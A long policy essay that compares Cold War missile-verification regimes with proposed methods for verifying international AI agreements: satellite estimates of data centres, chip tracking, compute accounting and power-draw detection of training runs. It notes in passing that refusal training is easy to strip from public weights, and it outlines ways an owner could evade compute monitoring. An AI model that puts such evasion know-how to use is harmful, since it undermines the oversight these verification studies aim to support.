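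These figures support Vaynman and Volpe on the timing, but also suggest that their account underplays the choice of what to limit. The 1964 proposal covered production, and the Americans could not use satellites to count rockets leaving a factory. SALT succeeded partly because it instead limited launchers, which the Americans could already count at known bases in 1963. The move to silos made this narrower limit good enough. When missiles could fly from simple pads, a stock of space rockets was a possible reserve of weapons, but it mattered much less once a useful missile force needed silos that satellites could see.

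The Soviet Union would probably have rejected the freeze even if missiles and space rockets had looked nothing alike. In 1964, it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. It also refused inspections where space rockets were not involved. After signing the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, it withdrew an earlier offer to accept two or three inspections under a complete ban and maintained that seismic instruments were enough. This account comes from the US arms control agency's own history, released by the LBJ Library (2025).

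The United States stopped asking for inspectors because satellites and silos let it check limits from outside the Soviet Union. Parity cannot explain that change, but the agreement also required parity, which made the Soviet Union want limits.

The separation resulted from choices about design and basing, and other countries may choose differently. Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and tested a solid-fuelled satellite rocket in 2022. Its missile and space programmes are therefore harder to distinguish than the American and Soviet ones were by 1970, although observers have so far been able to tell them apart.

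### Anti-satellite weapons

At first, satellites were fairly easy to identify. The Soviet Union named many of its missions Cosmos to hide their purpose, but Richelson describes how American analysts worked it out from the orbit, the launch site and even the wording of Soviet press announcements. Early spy satellites usually flew over the poles, so that the Earth turned beneath them and each pass covered new ground. Their cameras also needed much steadier spacecraft than civilian missions did. A weather satellite in a fixed orbit could not easily become a spy satellite, let alone a weapon.

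In 1967, the two superpowers joined the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verification. American officials had considered inspecting launches but decided against it, partly because the Soviet Union might then have demanded to inspect American spy satellite launches. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, since ground-based missiles delivered warheads more cheaply.

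By 1969, the Soviet Union had docked spacecraft with and without crews on board, as American analysts recorded in the National Archives' *The Soviet Space Program*. A spacecraft that can manoeuvre close enough to a satellite to repair it can also get close enough to destroy it. Analysts could still tell what most satellites were doing. A 1973 estimate in the Nixon Library sorted Soviet launches by programme and identified most of them as military or intelligence missions. But knowing a spacecraft's current job no longer ruled out its later use as a weapon.

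Integration also rose. In the 1960s, military satellites mostly watched nuclear forces or carried messages to them. By the 1980s, ordinary armies and navies depended on satellites for navigation, communication and finding targets, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying. As a result, an inspector examining a satellite could learn about much more than a nuclear arsenal.

Both superpowers were developing anti-satellite weapons, and in 1978 President Jimmy Carter's administration opened talks on a ban. The talks soon ran into the problem of what negotiators called residual capability, the ability of a spacecraft with another purpose to attack a satellite. The Soviet side repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, the reusable American spaceplane that first flew in 1981. The Americans refused because they considered it a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to find a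 way for the Soviet Union to verify that it would never serve as a weapon. The Americans, in turn, suspected that Soviet satellites had hidden capabilities.

The anti-satellite talks had stalled by December 1979, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and relations collapsed. That June, the same two governments had signed SALT II, a second treaty on missiles. This is good evidence for the theory, because general hostility would have prevented both agreements. It is not conclusive, because the missile negotiators had been at work for a decade, while the anti-satellite talks had lasted about a year.

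In 1981 and 1982, the Soviet Union proposed new limits, including a draft treaty against placing any weapon in orbit. President Ronald Reagan's administration rejected the proposals, and Secretary of State George Shultz cited verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe count this as a second failed attempt, although the two sides hardly negotiated.

The administration gave its reasons in a 1984 report to Congress. It argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. The Soviet Union regularly docked spacecraft and could use docking as cover to develop a spacecraft that would manoeuvre into a satellite's path or explode beside it. Cooperative inspection might help, but inspectors might ask for access to American systems that the Soviet Union merely alleged were weapons. The administration considered this "an unacceptable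 risk" to secret information and warned that inspections could also harm civilian uses of space.

The report thus describes both the detection problem and the disclosure problem, almost exactly as Vaynman and Volpe later defined them. But the US government had another reason to oppose a ban at the time. It was about to test an anti-satellite missile carried by a fighter aircraft, and the CIA had judged in 1983 that the Soviet Union could do little to protect its satellites from the missile. A government that expects to be ahead has an incentive to conclude that verification is impossible. The Carter administration's experience is more persuasive, because that administration wanted a ban and still could not define one that both sides could check.

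The failure also depended on what the negotiators were trying to prohibit. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its own anti-satellite tests in 1983, and in 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet halt continued. A test that destroys a satellite is hard to hide, so neither side needed to settle whether the Shuttle was a weapon. This restraint was informal and did not limit weapons that already existed. When full talks resumed between 1987 and 1989, American officials stressed that a ban would require on-site inspection, but they would not accept the security risks of allowing it. They also worried about spying during missile inspections, but in 1987 they accepted those inspections within limits.

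### What the INF Treaty banned

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Ballistic missiles follow an arc after their engines burn out, while cruise missiles fly like small aircraft. The ban covered missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads, so inspectors did not have to find out which kind a missile carried. A complete ban also has an advantage over a numerical limit, because a single missile of a banned type is enough to prove a violation.

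The INF Treaty required each side to give the other a list of its missiles, launchers, bases and support facilities. The list included photographs and the dimensions and weights of each type, and the two governments updated it every six months. Inspectors then visited the declared sites to check the starting numbers. They watched crews burn, blow up, cut apart or launch the missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

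Each side could also make short-notice visits to sites on the list, including former ones. The inspectors flew to an agreed entry point and named the site only after landing, and the hosts had nine hours to take them there. The treaty allowed each side 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185.

### Similar missiles at Votkinsk

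The hardest verification problem arose at a factory in Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains. The factory had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, although they were not interchangeable, and both missiles travelled in closed canisters. Satellite images could not have disproved a Soviet claim that an SS-20 was an SS-25.

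The two governments agreed that up to 30 American inspectors could live at Votkinsk and watch the factory gate around the clock. The inspectors could check any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. They X-rayed part of each missile through its canister to check the second stage, and could have a canister opened eight times a year. Other inspectors used neutron detectors at bases that had switched from the SS-20 to the SS-25, because the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern of radiation from the SS-25's single warhead.

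| Feature | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (allowed) | How inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | About 5,000 km | Over 10,000 km | Not visible on the ground |
| First stage | Similar outside | Similar outside | No use from the outside |
| Second stage | Different dimensions | Different dimensions | X-ray at the factory gate |
| Warheads | Three | One | Neutron detector at the base |

These methods revealed very little beyond what the inspectors needed. The inspectors stayed at the gate, without touring the production lines, and saw only part of the missile's interior. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The arrangement still caused friction. In March 1990, the Soviet side moved a few missiles out without an X-ray while the two governments argued about how the machine should operate.

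Votkinsk also shows a limit of distinguishability as Vaynman and Volpe define it. Nobody could have confused the SS-20 or the SS-25 with a civilian product, but inspectors had to tell the two missiles apart because the treaty banned the SS-20 and allowed the SS-25. Even where military and civilian technologies look completely different, an agreement may create a distinction that is harder to check.

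The theory also does not fully explain why the Soviet Union accepted such inspections in 1987 after refusing them in 1964. Missiles had become easier to distinguish by then, which should have made inspectors less necessary. Gorbachev's wish to end an expensive arms race is the more obvious explanation. Once he became willing to accept inspections, the Americans grew more cautious. In 1987 they stopped seeking the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, partly to protect their own secret facilities.

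### Why the inspections stopped and the treaty ended

The treaty had no end date, but its inspections were limited to 13 years and stopped in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe see this limit as a response to integration. Armed forces used shorter-range missiles for more kinds of tasks than intercontinental ones and often stationed them with other units. Both governments worried that inspectors would spy on other weapons and factories. Ending the visits reduced that risk, but it also left each side to find any new missiles by itself.

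In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence officials, Russia used this exception to fly the missile well beyond 500 kilometres, then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test might have looked permissible by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

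Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019, Russia showed a launcher and a canister to journalists and foreign officials, but neither could establish the missile's range, because a cruise missile's range depends largely on the fuel inside it. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. American officials also pointed out that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned types.

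Baker finds no known major failure in the verification system that the two countries built for the INF Treaty and expanded for later agreements on long-range weapons. According to Baker, the system detected the few serious violations attempted. That is a fair reading of the 9M729 case if the aim was only to detect the missile. But national intelligence found it years after testing had begun, when there were no longer any inspections that might have helped the two sides agree on the facts.

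### Hickey's four proposals for AI

Hickey takes the INF Treaty as a model for managing military AI. In his view, it worked because both sides considered intermediate-range missiles destabilising, and each was confident it could recognise the other's. Inspectors could also learn enough to verify compliance without discovering many other secrets. He concludes that the United States and China would first have to agree on which dangers from AI they share, which they had not done when he wrote in 2024. He then proposes red lines, information sharing, national technical means and limits on weapons platforms.

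A red line would prohibit a particular kind of model or ability. Hickey suggests banning models that can replicate themselves, or keeping military models so specialised that they are clearly different from those used in the economy. The second idea conflicts with the trend towards more general models that he describes elsewhere. The INF Treaty's red line was a range in kilometres, and a flight test could show that a missile had crossed it. Even so, Russia and the United States argued for years over whether one missile's range was 480 kilometres or more than 500. A model's ability to replicate itself depends on the tools and instructions it receives during a test, so whether it had crossed a red line would be much easier to dispute. Developers can train a released model to refuse dangerous requests, but these restrictions are easy to remove if the weights are public.

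Governments would share information by exchanging the results of tests that measure what their models can do, and might eventually inspect each other's models. Hickey expects allies to begin, with the United States and China starting on less sensitive subjects. This resembles the INF data exchange, but each missile on that list was an object with a location, so inspectors could go to a base and check whether the listed number was there. A list of models cannot be checked this way, because a government can truthfully report one version and keep another with the same origin but different abilities. It would also have good reason to hide some test results. Hickey's example is a test showing that a model can detect the movements of an adversary's mobile nuclear launchers.

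Hickey proposes using AI to support verification by national technical means. General-purpose models could combine satellite images, radio signals and text, and might detect patterns in how an army deploys its weapons that human analysts miss. Deception would be harder if a state had to falsify several kinds of evidence at once. This could well improve the monitoring of missiles, troops and large data centres, but it would do much less to reveal what a model inside a data centre can do. The United States caught the 9M729 because a missile has to be flight-tested before anyone can rely on it and other countries can observe the tests, whereas a developer can test a model thousands of times inside a building.

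The inspections at Votkinsk are even harder to copy. A missile more than 16 metres long had to leave the factory through a gate, where inspectors could measure it, but model weights can leave a data centre over a cable. A model's owner can also fine-tune it the day after inspectors approve it, whereas an SS-25 that passed the X-ray would still be an SS-25 a year later. Hickey, who recognises part of this problem, thinks visits to data centres deserve further study but is less hopeful about identifying the model inside a weapon.

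He therefore has more confidence in his last proposal, which is to limit the weapons platforms that carry AI. Of his proposals, this one most resembles the INF Treaty, which also limited the vehicle and left what it carried largely unregulated. Before destroying a missile, a country could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system and keep both. A similar agreement on AI could eliminate a class of autonomous missile, but each country would still have the model that guided those missiles and could install it in another weapon.

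## What a rival can see of data, algorithms and chips

In 1972, the United States could do without inspectors because it could count Soviet missile silos by satellite. AI arms control would be far easier if a state could also check its rival's data, algorithms and chips without entering a building. This is partly possible for large collections of chips, but data and algorithms leave nothing to photograph. Even someone with copies of them would often learn little about their purpose.

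### Data and algorithms

Hickey gives data a low rating mainly because pre-training data is so general. Any developer that wants a capable model collects text, images and code on every subject, so an army training its own general-purpose model would start from much the same material as a company. Developers are also running out of new text on the internet and will probably turn to synthetic data. Existing models generate this data, so outsiders would not see anyone collecting it.

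Fine-tuning data reveals more than pre-training data because people choose it for a particular task. Thousands of labelled radar images of mobile missile launchers leave little doubt about what a model is for. But a fine-tuning set is also much smaller, so its owner can keep it on a few disks in a locked room, and fine-tuning is too brief to stand out. A rival would need a spy or have to hack into the owner's network to find the data. Even then, some sets would not show whether the model was meant for military use. A model fine-tuned to plan a company's deliveries, for instance, could be adapted to plan an army's supplies.

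Hickey gives algorithms the lowest rating. The main ideas behind today's models are public, and the same training methods work for a shopping assistant and an intelligence analyst's assistant. Developers keep their refinements secret, but they have commercial reasons to do so, so secrecy doesn't indicate a military purpose.

Hidden progress in algorithms also makes a count of chips less informative, because an intelligence service that has located every AI chip in a country could still be surprised by a model developed there. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers credited this in part to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence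 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

### How the supply chain limits the number of chips

Chips are easier to track because few companies can make the best ones. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML has few customers and sells under export controls, so Hickey considers the machines fairly traceable. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

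A government with good information about this chain can estimate the most that a rival could produce. Chinese firms cannot buy EUV machines, so Huawei, the main Chinese supplier of AI chips, is stuck at 5–7 nm-class manufacturing, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Smaller numbers denote more advanced generations of technology. Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's.

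An estimate of how many chips could have been made for a country is probably the strongest evidence that an outside state can gather about its AI inputs, because the country cannot train models on more chips than that. But the estimate is a national total and does not show where the chips are. It is also easier for the United States and its allies to make, because they supply the machines and the designs. China has to judge American capacity from satellites, spies and whatever American companies publish.

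### Colossus 2 from above

Large numbers of chips need equipment that is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has all three. It belongs to SpaceX, whose AI business used to be a separate company, xAI. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power, the electricity available for computing equipment alone, at 946 megawatts. By November, one other site tracked by Epoch AI had more, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The table shows the construction of Colossus 2 over time, with compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed.

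| Date | Visible from above | Estimated IT power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Batteries in place, gas turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | First array of large cooling fans running, second half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Enough cooling for about 850 MW, third building half roofed | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building and three more cooling arrays | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

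When analysts have only images of a data center, they start with the fans on its cooling units. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a cooling unit of a given type and size can remove. Analysts can multiply that figure by the number of units and allow for heat from other equipment to get the IT power. They can then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the servers and network, to get the number of chips.

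The method can be very accurate. It gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google data centre in Omaha, close to the figure of about 212 calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

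The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer than that, but only because SpaceX published much of the information behind it. The prospectus for its stock market listing describes two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia processors and one of at least 220,000, which together use about 830 megawatts. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14 per cent for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts. The cooling and gas turbines in the images are consistent with this figure, but a rival with only the images would know much less. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4 either way, a site with 440,000 chips could look like one with anything from 314,000 to 616,000. The owner could leave more than 100,000 chips out of its declaration, or hide them in the building, without the images revealing it.

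Images are better at exposing large exaggerations. In January 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Limits on visible equipment are also easy to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the older Colossus 1 site in April 2025, when the company had permits for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

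The same study found satellite images more useful for following construction than for monitoring a finished data centre, which changes little on the outside. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the local utility has connected the site to the grid. Musk said this would supply almost a gigawatt more, which the utility did not confirm. The connection may also make Colossus 2 harder to monitor, because analysts can count turbines but cannot see how much electricity a cable is carrying.

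### A Chinese data centre and the ones nobody has found

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because Huawei has published less about it. Analysts used satellite images to judge when each building had started operating, looking for the coloured blur left by turning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers, and parked cars. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated the site's power capacity at 170 megawatts and its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the analysts inferred from Huawei's sales that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. They then compared their power estimate with the capacity of the substation and backup generators.

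Those comparisons support the power figure but don't confirm the type of chip, which greatly affects compute. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. If Huawei had secretly filled the same halls with Nvidia chips like those in Memphis, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and its fans and substation could look the same.

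A rival also has to find the data centres. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. An intelligence agency should do better than a research group that relies mostly on public sources, but some gaps would be hard for anyone to fill. Sites below 100 megawatts attract little attention. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external cooling fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power, which would help monitors with new sites but not with existing ones.

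*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. It lists intelligence work, including human sources and intercepted communications, as a method that a state may be able to use alone, but describes its effectiveness as unclear. Evidence from spies is also hard for other countries to check in a treaty dispute.

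### What the chips are doing, and for whom

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it trains models or runs them. Hickey suggested in 2024 that a rival might recognise training from its extreme power and water use and the heat it gives off, but he also noted that most inference with the leading models takes place in large data centres, which need power and cooling too. Musk called Colossus 2 a training cluster, while Epoch AI lists three users: SpaceX's AI business, the model developer Anthropic, and Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. All three may train models there, run them for customers, or both, and the split between training and running models can change within hours. Epoch AI's figures show how much power the site can use, which may be more than it actually uses.

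Some chips may become specialised for inference, and Hickey cites researchers who expect these to be distinguishable from training chips. That would help an inspector in the building or someone with the purchase records, but a satellite image would not show the difference. At VNET Bayin Ulanqab, another large site in Inner Mongolia, the evidence of training is the operator's statement that it handles training requests, as reported in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The customer's identity is also uncertain, and Epoch AI describes the chips as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

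A data centre can change customers with little effect on the building, as happened at Colossus 1. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The chips stayed where they were, and the public knows about the new user because the companies announced the deal. If a defence ministry had secretly rented the same chips, the cooling fans would have run the same way, so a rival watching them could not have told the difference.

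AI Frontiers imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead in AI, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The article responds to a proposal that great powers deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the projects involved. Under such a policy, misjudging what the chips are for could start a conflict.

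### Export controls as a test of tracking

The United States has been trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, when it began to require export licences for them. This effort is the best available test of whether a government can track chips around the world. The rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case for chips comparable to Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful model. In September, however, ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026) reported that US restrictions had left China with no new supply of advanced chips from Nvidia or its competitor AMD, and that DeepSeek was switching to Huawei's chips.

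Legal chip sales are easy to track because the seller knows the buyer and the quantity. They could also be very large. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Smuggled chips are much harder to count. In December 2025, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which would be some 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The gap between the low and central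 estimates is larger than the number of chips at Horinger.

Chinese developers can use chips located outside China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot trained models partly on restricted American chips in other countries, such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, and the public evidence is thin. But the method is plausible, because customers routinely rent chips over the internet. The United States could therefore know which building held the chips and still be wrong about who was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers or takes a similar measure.

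American officials can track chips more easily than treaty monitors could, because the main sellers are American companies and prosecutors can demand their records and arrest smugglers on American soil. Even so, outside estimates of how many chips have been diverted differ by more than a factor of ten. Export controls seem to have kept China short of chips overall. A rival could probably verify that a country does not have several million chips, but not that its army lacks the few thousand it might need to fine-tune and run a model that someone else has trained.

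### Whether armed forces use older chips

A rival might still be able to infer what chips are for if armed forces and civilians bought different kinds. In 2024, Hickey expected armed forces to rely mostly on older generations of chips, even after they adopted general-purpose models. In the field, durability, security and reliability often matter more than speed, and military AI at the time consisted mainly of small models for narrow tasks. If he was right, a large purchase of the newest chips would suggest a civilian buyer.

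The argument still makes sense for a computer inside a drone or a missile, where there is little room or power. It works less well for planning, research and intelligence analysis, which Hickey recognised as possible exceptions. Models for these tasks can run in data centres, on the same chips that companies use. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government agencies, including facilities for secret and top-secret work. It planned to offer both its own AI chips and Nvidia's. The announcement shows that classified work is moving to leading-edge chips, although it is unclear how much of this computing the armed forces will use, because the customers include civilian agencies.

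Export controls have also made the type of chip a weaker sign of military use. Chinese companies with purely commercial aims now use less advanced chips because they cannot buy better ones, so a warehouse full of Ascend processors could belong to DeepSeek or to the Chinese army.

### AI as a monitoring tool

Hickey wants AI to support national technical means because satellites and sensors have become so cheap that analysts receive far more data than they can examine. He suggests that general-purpose models could help track compute and check compliance with export controls, and that cheaper analysis might allow companies and non-profit groups to take part in verification. Researchers at Epoch AI already use AI tools to search local permit databases and to find the addresses of data centres they could not locate in satellite images.

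Daley replies that the same analysis can extract secrets from the data that states hand over to prove compliance. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a new model is due. The other side can also store the data and examine it again with better models years later, so a government has to guess what a rival will eventually learn from figures that seem harmless today.

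Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears such analysis releases less data, leaving its rival less certain and inclined to ask for more. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

His objection applies mainly to data that a government can withhold. A government cannot stop a rival from photographing its data centres, so AI should still make large sites easier to find and measure. Records of what the chips are computing have to come from inside the building, and AI gives the owner more reason to refuse to share them.

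## How a limit on large training runs would be checked

A limit on large training runs would depend on records that only the owners of data centres can supply. Daley's reference case is a demanding agreement of this kind, under which the United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began, and let the other side monitor it. Both countries could still train models of any size, but neither could surprise the other with a larger one.

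Daley assumes that both governments would value this warning enough to accept some monitoring. Each would pass laws requiring AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A secretariat run by both countries would compare the records with lists of chips, and ask for access to a site if the two did not match. Other countries that host the chips would have to cooperate too. Such a secretariat would be unusual. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, and in 58 of them the two parties inspected each other directly.

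### The size of a training run

The compute used in a training run is the product of four numbers:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run amounts to

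100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Daley does not propose a threshold. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes, at 40 per cent utilisation, would take to perform that many operations, a tenth as many, and as many as the run in the example.

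| Chips | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 90 days |
| 1.1 million (about the size of Colossus 2 in mid-2026) | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 8 days |

If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would hardly matter, because the chips would be obsolete before the run ended. A cluster of 10,000 would need more than nine months, which gives inspectors some time to find it. The largest known sites could finish a forbidden run in less than three days, so monthly visits there would be useless. Daley therefore wants the chips to report during training, and wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

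Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover smaller runs, but then a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be enough to break the agreement within a year, so inspectors would have far more sites to watch.

The parties would also have to define an operation. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones, so an hour of chip time can count as twice as many operations in one format as in the other. A developer could stop a run just below the threshold, save the weights and resume later under another name, so the treaty would have to add up all the compute that went into a model, including any used for earlier models it was built from.

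### Finding and counting the chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into three checks: that declared computing was what the owner claimed, that known data centres did no undeclared computing, and that no large stock of chips is hidden elsewhere. No single method does all three.

| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips that have gone missing | Number, type and location of chips | Could start now, with access |
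| Location reports from chips | Chips that have left their declared area | Approximate location | Proposed; chips need better security |
| Network taps and tamper-evident records | Altered records and undeclared data traffic | Potentially all data passing between chips | Proposed designs |
| Power meters | Training at a site declared for inference | Timing and intensity of work | Tested on chips and in simulations |
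| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Models, code and data, unless a secure cluster protects them | Works for inference; no shared cluster yet |
| Security features on chips | Undeclared programs or data | Potentially everything the chip does | On sale, but not secure enough against states |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Whatever staff know | Could start soon |
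| National intelligence | Any of these violations | No agreed limit | In use |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would begin by having inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspectors could do this now, with existing technology, if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

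The count is accurate only if the list it starts from is complete. One think tank believes smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If those chips were in a single cluster and matched the ones in the example, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

A server might also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using servers in several places can narrow down the area. This method reveals less about a site than a visit would, but it relies on a secret key stored in the chip to identify it. An owner who extracted the key could put it in another device at the declared site and move the chip elsewhere.

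### Accounting for chip time

A chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, so Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of the chips' activities, inspectors check it, and the owner then shows that the chip time left unaccounted for is too little for a violation.

At the speeds used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days, so its owner would have to account for slightly more than two-thirds of them to rule out a forbidden run. A site the size of Colossus 2 has about 400 million chip-days a year, and a forbidden run would use 0.7 per cent of them. If the threshold stays the same, the accounts have to become more exact as countries build more data centres.

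The owner must also be unable to rewrite the register. Network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, could help by producing a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. Inspectors could keep the hashes while the owner kept the data, and later ask to check a sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of everything that enters and leaves a cluster, using no processor that both sides have to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper, recommends a system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. The system would protect the taps through repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

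### Telling training from inference by power use

Owners could declare that a data centre only runs finished models. If training uses power differently from running finished models, power measurements could show that the declaration is false. During training, thousands of chips compute at high power, then use less power while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Running finished models has no such steady rhythm, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

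Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for finding this rhythm with a meter outside the owner's control. The rhythm drifts, since one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run. Their method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

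V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ · Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames and k_j is the path's frequency in frame j. L compares the power at that frequency with the median power in the frame, on a logarithmic scale, so a strong rhythm raises the score. The second sum measures how far the path jumps between frames, and λ, which is set to 1, is the penalty for each step. A slowly drifting rhythm therefore scores better than random noise, because a path has to jump about to follow the peaks in noise. Inspectors would set the alarm threshold so that only 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run exceed it.

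In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the owner did not try to hide them. A simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, had a detection rate of 98 per cent, but this fell to 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

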